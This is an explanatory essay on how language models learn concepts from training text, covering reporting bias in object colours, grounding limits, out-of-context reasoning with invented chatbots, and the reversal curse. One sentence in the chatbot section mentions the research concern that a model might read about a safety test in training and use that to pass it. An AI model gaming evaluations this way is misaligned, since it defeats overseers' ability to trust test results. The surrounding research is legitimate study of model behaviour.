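# How language models learn concepts from human-written text, and what happens when the text is wrong

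## What it means for a language model to learn a concept from text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous collection of writing, mostly by people, such as web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Nobody enters facts about dogs by hand, but the model can define a dog, tell a story about one and answer whether a Great Dane would fit in a bicycle basket, so it must have learned something like a concept of dogs from the training text.

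People sometimes describe what dogs are like, and sometimes mention a dog while writing about something else. They also lie, joke, repeat each other's mistakes and leave out whatever they expect the reader to know. To understand what a language model learns from each kind of writing, and what happens when the writing is wrong, we need to know what training does with a sentence.

### What training does with a sentence

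Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" and keeps every other word whole. Such fragments let a model process a word that nobody had written before.

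Training then turns the text into a long series of guesses. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this with the token that the human writer actually put there, and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions to more than a trillion numbers that fix its output) so that this token would get a somewhat higher probability next time. For a text with tokens *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and parameters Θ, training tries to raise the sum

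$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where *k* is the number of earlier tokens that the model can take into account. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about −0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about −4.6, so bad guesses cost far more than middling ones.

The formula has no term for meaning, truth or the kind of sentence being predicted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contains an invented animal that illustrates this. One sentence defines it: "A 'whatpu' is a small, furry animal native to Tanzania." Another only uses the word: "We were traveling in Africa and we saw these very cute whatpus." The researchers put both sentences in a prompt, but suppose they had been in the training text. A human reader would take the first as a definition and the second as an anecdote.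 In training, both would be strings of tokens to predict, with "animal" due after "a small, furry" and "whatpus" after "these very cute". The training objective, in the paper's words, "weights every token equally".

Developers filter junk out of the training data and give more weight to sources such as Wikipedia, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. But these choices apply to whole documents, and a definition within a document gets no special treatment. If a model relies more on dictionary-like sentences than on anecdotes, it must have learned this from regularities in the text.

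Text about the whatpu can reach a model during pretraining, during fine-tuning or in a prompt. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The parameters start out random, and the model trains on as many as several trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training of the same model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A large commercial pretraining run may take months, while a fine-tuning run typically takes minutes to hours. Learning from a prompt, called in-context learning, changes no parameters. A user pastes in the definition or a few whatpu sentences, and the model can use them only while they stay in the prompt, so it retains nothing about the whatpu after the conversation ends. A sentence in the prompt remains available word for word, whereas a sentence from training survives only as small changes to parameters that the model also uses for everything else.

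### One animal by two routes

The first whatpu sentence is a description, which states what something is like or how it behaves. Each property it assigns (size, fur, homeland) is an attribute. The second sentence is an example, which shows an instance or a use without stating the rule. Many papers call this a "demonstration".

A learner that already knows about animals can infer much that the description of the whatpu doesn't state. Animals eat and breathe, so the whatpu does too. Furry animals are mammals, so it presumably feeds its young on milk. A learner without this knowledge of animals could only repeat the words of the description.

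Suppose instead that the learner never meets a definition, only sentences such as these:

- The whatpus got into the grain store again last night.
- She tucked the whatpu inside her coat until it stopped shivering.
- My brother is allergic to whatpus, so we sat outside.

The first sentence suggests something that moves about by itself, probably eats grain and annoys people. The second shows that it is small enough to fit inside a coat and that someone cares whether it is cold. The third suggests fur, but only to a learner that has seen people write similar things about cats. A learner could not infer the connection to Tanzania from these three sentences, and the definition gives no hint that whatpus raid grain stores or that anyone picks them up.

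Linguists have long relied on evidence of this second kind. Their usual motto is J. R. Firth's line from 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a learner can infer that they have something in common without reading a definition of either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, imagine a child who does not know the word "ski" and hears three remarks about Susie, snow and mountains. The child can work out that "ski" is a verb for a winter activity that involves sliding downhill.

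The two routes blend into each other in real text. In *LECAT*, a study of how models learn about categories, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) collected excerpts from The Pile, a large public training corpus. One explicitly describes a skyscraper as a tall, continuously habitable building. In another, a hunter says that he hated to shoot "such a small moose". He states nothing about moose in general, but "such" implies that he expected a bigger one, so a reader who knows how people talk can infer the general rule from a sentence about an exception. A third mentions two kitchen knives, "both blunt and rusted", where the rust helps explain why they lack the sharpness expected of a knife.

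### Five things that "having the concept" can mean

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. One view holds that it is an ability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. The rival view holds that concepts are mental representations that make such abilities possible. The dispute has practical consequences for language models because each view suggests different tests for whether a model has a concept.

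The easiest test is to ask the model for the definition, and it passes if it replies "a small, furry animal native to Tanzania." The second is to describe a creature that is new to the model, perhaps a scaly one from Peru, and ask whether it could be a whatpu. The third is to have the model use the word in a sentence of its own, with the right plural and with the whatpu doing something a small animal could do. The fourth is to ask about consequences, such as whether a whatpu belongs on a list of African mammals or could pull a cart. The fifth is to examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier) on them or look for an internal feature, a direction or unit that responds to whatpus.

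*Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) points out that hearing the word "dog" gives a person access to everything they know about dogs, and that people also use the concept to classify and think about things when they are not talking. Since a concept involves more than a definition, the most useful sense of "concept" for a language model is whatever lets it sort cases, draw inferences and use the word correctly. Reciting a definition or having an internal pattern for the concept is evidence that a model has learned it, but not proof.

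A model can pass one of these tests and fail another because each can be passed by a different shortcut. It may have memorised the definition. A model that has predicted "native to Tanzania" after "small, furry animal" often enough can reproduce the sequence and still omit the whatpu when someone asks for Tanzanian animals. Correct use may require little knowledge of whatpus, since "we saw two whatpus by the road" would be just as fine a sentence about ostriches. A model may sort examples by a single attribute, accepting anything small, and so wrongly accept a small lizard. Drawing consequences is harder to fake because the model has to combine the whatpu with knowledge from quite different documents, but it may fail only because it lacks that other knowledge. A pattern inside the network that tracks whatpus might have no influence on what the model writes. It is also possible to pass the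 test of use and fail the test of definition, as most fluent speakers would with "although".

Even a single attribute can hide several abilities. Mun and colleagues take the link between airplanes and speed, and distinguish memorisation (completing "Airplanes are" with "fast") from generalisation (red airplanes are fast as well, since colour makes no difference) and from what they call contextual flexibility (strong engines make "fast" more apt, broken engines less). Their measure needs no questions. It takes the log-probability that the model gives to the target word and subtracts that of the model's most probable next token:

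$$G = \log p(\text{target}) - \log p(\text{most probable token})$$

A value of zero means that "fast" is the model's first choice, and lower values mean that it is further below the first choice. A model with flexible knowledge should score highest for airplanes with strong engines. Plain airplanes and red airplanes should come next, at about the same level, followed by airplanes with broken engines and finally "slow airplanes", which are by definition not fast. A model that had only memorised "airplanes are fast" would not be expected to produce that order.

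Even in the best case, there may be limits to what text can teach. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) separates the concept of cats, which is the starting point for recognising a cat, from the concept of the word "cat", which lets one interpret the word and infer what a speaker may be using it for. The paper argues that an older family of methods, which represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs, should be used to model the concept of the word. The same distinction applies to any learner trained only on text. Such a learner can sort written descriptions of animals, but it can't fairly be expected to recognise a whatpu by sight. How much this limits its concept depends on the attribute. People mostly know an animal's homeland from words anyway, but not the exact shade of its fur.

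### Four ways in which text can be unreliable

Text can fall short of the facts in ways that call for different checks.

- It can be false. A website claims that whatpus lay eggs, and they do not.
- It can mislead while being partly true. A newspaper reports, correctly, that whatpus killed forty hens last year, and leaves out that dogs killed four thousand.
- It can omit the obvious. Nobody bothers to write that a whatpu has two eyes, but the one-eyed whatpu at the zoo gets an article. Researchers use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often people write something and how often it is so.
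- It can be contradictory. One field guide has whatpus active at night and another has them active by day, or a description calls them shy while story after story shows one stealing food from a picnic table.

Training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so training on a false sentence makes its wording more probable, just as training on a true one would. A fact-checker reading the documents line by line could remove the false sentence, but would pass the newspaper report, because the error there is in the conclusion a reader draws. Line-by-line checking can't find omissions either, because the missing information isn't in the documents.

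If seven documents in ten have "night" and three have "day", and nothing else in the wording distinguishes them, the formula above is highest when the model gives "night" a probability of 0.7 and "day" 0.3. The model has then learned how often each claim appears in the literature, rather than how whatpus behave. If the wording reveals which field guide is which, the model can predict better by learning which guide makes which claim. Some contradictions are only apparent. "Moose are large" can be true even though the hunter's moose was small, because general statements of this sort allow exceptions, whereas "all whatpus sleep by day" is false if even one is awake at noon.

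### Why researchers write the text themselves

Nobody can tell from a finished commercial model which sentence taught it that moose are large. Thousands of descriptions and examples bear on the point, and each adjusted the same parameters. Companies seldom publish their training data. Public corpora usually come with little information about their contents, as noted in *LMEnt* (2025), which provides tools for finding passages about a given person or thing. The record of the training run does not help much either. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of average prediction error, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that a falling loss does not show which skill the model is acquiring.

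Even counting every sentence about moose would not show what causes a model to handle moose well. Animals with many textbook descriptions also appear in more stories, school quizzes and arguments, and any of these might explain why a model handles them well. Mun and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own analysis of public corpora, writing that its findings "remain correlational".

Researchers can get around this problem by changing the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a procedure for adding or removing documents relevant to a particular fact and observing how the model's knowledge of it changes. Other researchers invent the facts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) study whether a model can use in one language what it read in another. They call tracing facts through vast corpora "often intractable", and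 they wrote 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, including a company named Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appears in many different wordings, with a target set in advance of zero, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They then test the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions that never occur in training. Since the rest of the training text does not mention Cultramive, the model can only have learned about its bicycles from the planted documents. The facts with no exposures show how well the model does by guessing.

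Researchers can also use an invented subject to vary how a text is written while keeping its content the same. Mun and colleagues made up two categories, valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast, and added them to several versions of a collection of very simple stories. One version repeatedly states each category's trait outright, while others use instances, exceptions, revealing contexts or a mixture. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on each version. The underlying stories are the same, so differences between the trained models probably come from how the text links each category to its trait.

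Controlling a large model's training text is expensive. The GPT-3 researchers found that a bug had left some test material in their training data, but retraining the model would have cost too much. Most experiments therefore use either a small model trained from scratch or a large one that someone else has already pretrained. In the second case, the new text comes late and in a concentrated dose, after the model has already learned a great deal about animals and companies. A clean result shows what a kind of text can teach under those conditions. Each experiment still needs separate evidence that the same sentence would have the same effect when mixed into trillions of tokens, including text with an opposing effect.

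## Colour: what text says and leaves out about things seen

Sighted people learn the colour of a banana by looking at bananas. A model trained only on text depends on what people wrote, and people write for readers who have seen bananas. A recipe lists "two bananas". Writers usually mention the colour when it matters, for instance when the bananas are still green.

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of phrases from Google Books, which means it occurs more than four times as often. This is a simple case of reporting bias. Each mention of a green banana may be accurate, but a learner that took the counts at face value would conclude that most bananas are green.

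### The colours of 521 objects

To measure the effect more widely, Paik and colleagues built CoDa, the Color Dataset. They paid online workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven basic colours, and averaged the ratings into one distribution per object. Carrots, for example, got 0.797 for orange, 0.023 for brown and nothing for black. They threw out a few odd ratings, including those of a worker who rated stop signs equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

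Of the 521 objects, 198 have one typical colour (carrots, spinach), 208 have a few (apples) and 115 come in almost any colour (shirts, cars). Writers mention colour least for the first group, as expected if they skip the obvious. In Google Books, a colour word comes just before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few colours and 20.3% for objects that can have any.

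The counts also give a crude guess at an object's colour. If φ(*c*, *o*) is the number of times colour *c* comes before object *o*, then

$$P(c \mid o) = \frac{\varphi(c, o)}{\sum_{c'} \varphi(c', o)}$$

Even for objects with one typical colour, the colour with the highest share is the one that people chose in only 43.9% of cases.

Paik and colleagues then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". The models came from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, all tiny by current standards. On average, their colour rankings correlated more strongly with the text counts (about 0.63) than with the human ratings (0.40 to 0.43). Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias "inherently limits text-only training".

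### Larger models stop following the counts

The word "inherently" turned out to be too strong. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. It used one fixed prompt ("It is known that most bananas have the color") and recorded the probability each model gave to each of the eleven colours. For GPT-3 and PaLM, five questions with answers came before the prompt. The figures below show how often the top answer matched the human one.

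| Source of the answer | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in Google Books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, 335 million parameters | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, about 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The figures in the RoBERTa row are inflated because they use the best of ten prompts for each object. As GPT-3 gets larger, its answers at first correlate more closely with the text counts. That correlation then levels off at about 0.56, while the correlation with people's answers keeps rising, to 0.62. Liu and colleagues also looked at ten errors that the largest PaLM model made on single-colour objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others came from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was made.

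The worked examples matter a lot. Without them, the largest PaLM model falls to 53.0% on single-colour objects and the largest GPT-3 to 71.2%. Presumably the examples show what sort of answer is expected, which would mean that the models had learned more about colours than their answers without examples showed. A model that names the right colour in a quiz may still not use it in a story it writes, just as a model can define a rhyme scheme and fail to write in it.

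A model trained on text may do better than the counts because these cover only colour words placed just before the noun. The counts miss a picture book that explains over two pages that ripe bananas are yellow, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large models may simply have memorised more passages of this kind. They also suggest that large models have learned how people use "most", and that writers seldom combine that word with unusual colours. A model predicts better if it treats the contexts separately, with "green" before "banana" and "yellow" after "most bananas are", as with the two field guides that disagree about whatpus.

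I would therefore read the CoDa results as evidence about small models and adjacent words.

They don't show that the right colours are missing from text. But all 521 objects are common, and the results could be much worse for a fruit that only travel writers mention.

### How the colours relate to each other

Knowing colours also involves knowing that orange lies between red and yellow, and that purple is more like blue than like yellow. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text teaches this arrangement. They started from a study in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Averaging the samples that people called "red" gives a position for the word "red", and the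 researchers did this for the 18 most common terms. They converted the distance *d* between two terms into a similarity:

$$\text{sim} = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

At a distance of 10 the similarity is 0.90, at 50 it is 0.08, and beyond that all pairs count as simply different.

The researchers fed sentences such as "the skirt is red" to three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and recorded the activations for each colour word. They then compared the similarities between these activations with the similarities between the colours as people see them. BERT's best layer reached a rank correlation of 0.24. This means, roughly, that BERT's similarities match human perception 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, where chance would give 50%. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it is real but rough. A large language model isn't needed to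 get this far, since fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23.

A second test gave more impressive-looking results but is a worse guide than the first. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a sample's position in colour space from the model's activations, and it scored 0.76 for BERT on a scale where shuffled colours give about zero. But the input for each sample was an average over the names people had given it. Two similar greens get similar names, so the naming data already places them close together, whatever the model has learned. A miniature BERT scored 0.73 on this test, although its similarities in the first test were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

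In the same study, colour terms that often modify a noun directly, as in "a red skirt", and terms that go with many different nouns matched human perception better. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched it worse. Sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" gave no detectable advantage. The evidence is weak because it covers only 18 terms, but it suggests that the models learned the arrangement of colours mainly from varied use, and that outright statements added little.

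Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could use such an arrangement. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a prompt with 63 colour names and their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to mix. Most of the 63 were shades of one colour, such as red. The model then had to name the colour for a code from another region, such as the code for navy blue. Because the models might have memorised RGB tables from the web, the researchers also rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a wrong code but the relations between colours stayed the same. In a third version, they assigned the codes at random.

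The largest GPT-3 model got 23% right with the true codes, 21% with the rotated ones and 11% with the random ones, according to the results table (the paper's running text gives "over 40%"). Memorised tables can't explain the score with the rotated codes. But the scoring was lenient, since "blue" counted as correct for "navy blue". Blue was always among the examples, so a model could have scored by repeating the name of the nearest colour in the prompt. Patel and Pavlick report that exact matching gives lower scores but the same pattern.

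Their test with compass directions is less open to this objection. The largest model saw grids of zeros in which the position of a single 1 stood for north, east or northeast, and had to name directions the prompt had never shown, such as south and west. It got 30% right with the true directions, 29% with rotated ones and 8% with random ones. Guessing at random among the eight directions would get 13%, and the smaller models stayed near that in all three cases. So the largest model had learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and could sometimes work out new ones from the few it was shown.

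### Why the two findings are compatible

A model can correctly learn how colour words relate to each other and still associate bananas with green. It learns how "yellow" relates to other colours from every use of the word, including descriptions of taxis, raincoats and egg yolks, so text that mentions green bananas disproportionately often hardly affects this. But it learns the colour of bananas from the much smaller amount of text about bananas.

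Experiments on models trained with images fit this explanation. Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict object colours from the activations of several models, and tested it on new objects. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and 0.55 for the best text-only model. Abdou and colleagues tested two models trained on images or video as well as text, and found no major difference from text-only models in the arrangement of colours. Images seem to have helped more with facts about objects than with relations between colour words, although the second experiment was preliminary and used different models.

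People born blind also have to learn about colour without seeing it. Abdou and colleagues write that they show a "striking understanding" of which colours are similar and of the colours of objects, citing Saysani and colleagues (2018) for the first and Kim and colleagues (2020) for the second. They cite these studies against the view of philosophers from Locke onwards, who doubted that people born blind could acquire coherent knowledge of colour.

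Some of this knowledge has to come from other people's statements, because nobody can tell from a banana's taste or shape that it is yellow. Other facts can be inferred. Someone who knows how fruit grows can expect two ripe bananas from one bunch to match in colour, and someone who knows what stop signs are for can work out that they should all be the same colour, while two parked cars need not be. A language model could draw the same inferences, since people write a great deal about fruit and traffic.

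The comparison between blind people and language models has limits. If nobody mentions the colour of bananas, a blind person can get around this reporting bias by asking, but a model can't ask during pretraining. Blind people have also held and peeled bananas. Their knowledge shows that language can convey a lot about colour to someone who has never seen it, but it doesn't show that a fixed collection of text does.

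### Touch, movement and newer models

Colour may be an easy case, since people have short, common words for it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two surveys, which had 829 and 3,500 participants. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, have little to do with the senses. Others concern how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, or by acting with a particular part of the body.

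The models resembled people most on the non-sensory ratings, less on the sensory ones and hardly at all on the motor ones. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings. These results are consistent with the good CoDa scores of large models, because knowing that lemons are yellow is different from judging how far people experience a lemon with their hands, something writers rarely have a reason to spell out.

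Qiu and co-authors (2025) are more optimistic. They report that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from predicting language alone, and that it matches both people's judgments and patterns of brain activity. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a concept. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning arises from conceptual role, or how internal states relate to each other. On that view, a model that captures how colours relate to each other has an important part of their meaning. Someone who thinks the concept of red includes recognising red things will be less convinced, and so far no experiment on text-only models has given them a reason to change their mind.

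None of this evidence comes from the newest systems. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university that led the work. Testing the newest models would not settle the question, because the most capable ones no longer learn from text alone, as Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*. If such a model knows the colour of a banana, it may have learned it from photographs.

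### What the formal limit proves

Cheng and Cotterell try to prove limits on what any text-only system could do, however large. Their theorems concern whether a listener can recover what a speaker meant from the words of one utterance, which is a narrower question than the general limit on learning language that their title suggests. In an example they borrow from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that his colleague should bring him one. The colleague understands because he can see the building site.

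Call the intended meaning *M*, the utterance *U* and the context *C*. The entropy H(*M* | *U*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the meaning remains once the listener has the words. Two bits correspond to four equally likely options. This uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part remains even in context, and the paper assumes it is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The context would clear up the second part.

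The proof has two steps. A model computes its activations from the utterance, so they can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. A standard result called Fano's inequality then turns the remaining uncertainty into a ceiling on the probability *p* of guessing the meaning correctly:

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

Here |𝓜| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The formula gives an upper limit on accuracy, which may be far above what anyone can achieve. For example, if there are ten possible meanings and the words always narrow them down to four equally likely ones, the best guesser is right 25% of the time, while the formula allows up to about 66%.

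Colours form a continuous space, so the paper requires only a guess within a distance ε of the intended colour. It places reference points at least 2ε apart and argues that a close enough guess always identifies the reference point nearest to the intended colour. This seems too strong, because if the intended colour lies almost halfway between two reference points, a guess can be well within ε of it and still be closer to the wrong point. The argument works when the intended colours are themselves reference points, but it needs repair in the general case.

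The colour experiment uses 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour samples, and the speaker describes one of them, for instance as "darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell tried to recover the colour from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also been trained on images. They estimated a ceiling of 0.70 on the share of guesses that fall within 0.2 of the right colour, on a scale where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. All six models stayed below this ceiling, but that only weakly supports the estimate, because weak models would stay below it too. The estimate also relies on a trained classifier whose errors can make the ceiling too low.

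The first theorem is valid under its assumptions, but they are strict. Context includes everything except the current utterance, even the earlier conversation, so the listener in the theorem has less information than a chatbot with a long prompt. The limit also applies to sighted people, who can't tell from the words "darkish red" alone exactly which sample the speaker had in mind.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't limit what a corpus can teach about colours in general. Thousands of sentences by different writers can together reveal that ripe bananas are yellow and that yellow is close to orange, even if many are ambiguous on their own. But they can't reveal which banana a particular shopper meant by "the green one".

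## Chatbots that were described in training but never shown

The colour experiments tested whether models answer questions about bananas and carrots correctly. Text can also describe how someone behaves, so researchers can test whether a model trained on the description behaves that way itself.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without including any replies by Pangolin. They then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a question about the weather. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to use the description from its training to reply in German. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses or infers something from training text that is absent from the prompt, without writing out the steps. The researchers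 cared about it because a model might read about a safety test during training and later use that knowledge to pass the test.

### Three hundred copies or three hundred wordings

The first attempt failed. The researchers wrote one sentence describing each of seven chatbots, made 300 copies of each sentence and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on the copies. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot. The model behaved as described in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed even this small difference to errors in the automatic grading. Five passes through the data gave a worse score than one.

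For the second attempt, they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17%, and then to 37% when they added three more chatbots, each with descriptions and 50 sample replies. These three were not part of the test, but they showed the model that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. With the sample replies but no rewordings, accuracy stayed near zero. Rewording a tenth of the copies was enough to raise accuracy clearly above the 2% baseline.

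Berglund and colleagues leave open why rewording helps. A plausible explanation is that a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorising one string of words, but this doesn't work for 300 different sentences that have little in common except the link between Pangolin and German. If so, a fact that many people have put in their own words should affect a model's behaviour more than a fact from a press release that many websites copied.

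The average was 37%, but the rates varied widely between chatbots. The table shows how often two models behaved as described, after training on rewordings and the extra sample replies. LLaMA is a family of models from Meta. The GPT-3 figures are rounded to the nearest 10%.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | GPT-3, 175 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 76% |
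| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 15% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% | 2% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 1% |

Quokka is the easiest case because the model only has to recite a reply contained in the description. Without Quokka, GPT-3's average falls to about 25%. GPT-3 never answered in German as Pangolin, although Pangolin is the paper's main example.

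These figures also depend heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt. The average for the largest GPT-3 model ranged from 5% to 42% across seven prompts. The best prompt used the format of the sample replies, in which the chatbot notes what it has to do before doing it. This makes the task easier, and a model that writes out the note is no longer doing out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense.

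### Recalling a description is easier than acting on it

The researchers also asked the models to describe what each chatbot does. With enough training text, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest. Acting on the descriptions was harder and depended more on model size. On the standard prompt, accuracy rose from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% for the largest.

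Some of that increase comes from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, not from remembering the description. A model that doesn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe will fail as Aardvark even if it remembers what Aardvark does. To separate the two, Berglund and colleagues put the instruction in the prompt. All models did better, and larger models again did better than smaller ones, so the main results reflect both how well a model uses the description and how well it performs the task. GPT-3 had already learned to write German in pretraining, and the researchers acknowledge that describing a task the model had never seen performed would be a tougher test.

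Combining two statements was also harder for the models. In one version, some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best average score was 9%. But the GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one particular prompt, even though they had failed to do so in the simpler test with the standard prompt. A zero in the table therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing from the description.

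All this training used a small set of documents that were almost entirely about chatbots. When the researchers mixed in ordinary web text, accuracy fell only slightly, even when it made up 80% of the data. This is somewhat reassuring, but in pretraining, sentences about Pangolin would make up only a tiny share of the data.

### A fact learned in one direction

Rewording doesn't help with every question about a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact came in 30 wordings. For some facts the name always came before the description, and for others always after.

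When the training text put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time, partly because a whole description is harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the order of the training text, these scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%. In one run, the correct name was no more likely than a random one after a prompt containing the description, with average log-probabilities of −10.47 and −10.28 respectively.

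A model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A", which the researchers called the reversal curse. They tried larger models, more facts with more wordings, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. However, nearly all the models could make this inference every time when the fact was in the prompt.

The training objective is a likely reason. Training on a sentence that names Daphne Barrington and then her film adjusts the parameters so that the film becomes more probable after her name. The objective does not require her name to become more probable after the film. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments. The failures came from the order of the text, not from a misunderstanding of how relations reverse. When the training text used both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in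 both directions.

Some sentences shouldn't be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is only shorthand for a valid inverse, which many statements lack. For example, if Pangolin answers in German, it doesn't follow that whoever answers in German is Pangolin. Daphne Barrington's film is a fair test of reversal because the description fits only her.

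The order of information in training text also affects behaviour. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA models on instructions for answering particular questions. Some instructions gave the question first ("Answer this question with that answer") and others gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"), though both would mean the same thing to a human reader. The models followed more than 80% of the question-first instructions, but accuracy on the answer-first ones stayed below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

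### How much of the curse remains

Well-known facts appear in both orders somewhere on the web, which can hide the problem. To look for it in a commercial model, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the tests with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. But LLaMA models without such training showed the same pattern.

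*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even training on the entire internet wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. It proposes training on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

More recent evidence suggests that the facts are often in the model but hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%.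 Reversed questions were harder than direct ones in free recall, but not in multiple choice. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

The reversal curse is weaker in the largest commercial models than it was in the 2023 experiments, but ordinary training hasn't removed it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 still scored near 0% on reversed facts after standard training. Training the model on a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the name the model later had to supply.

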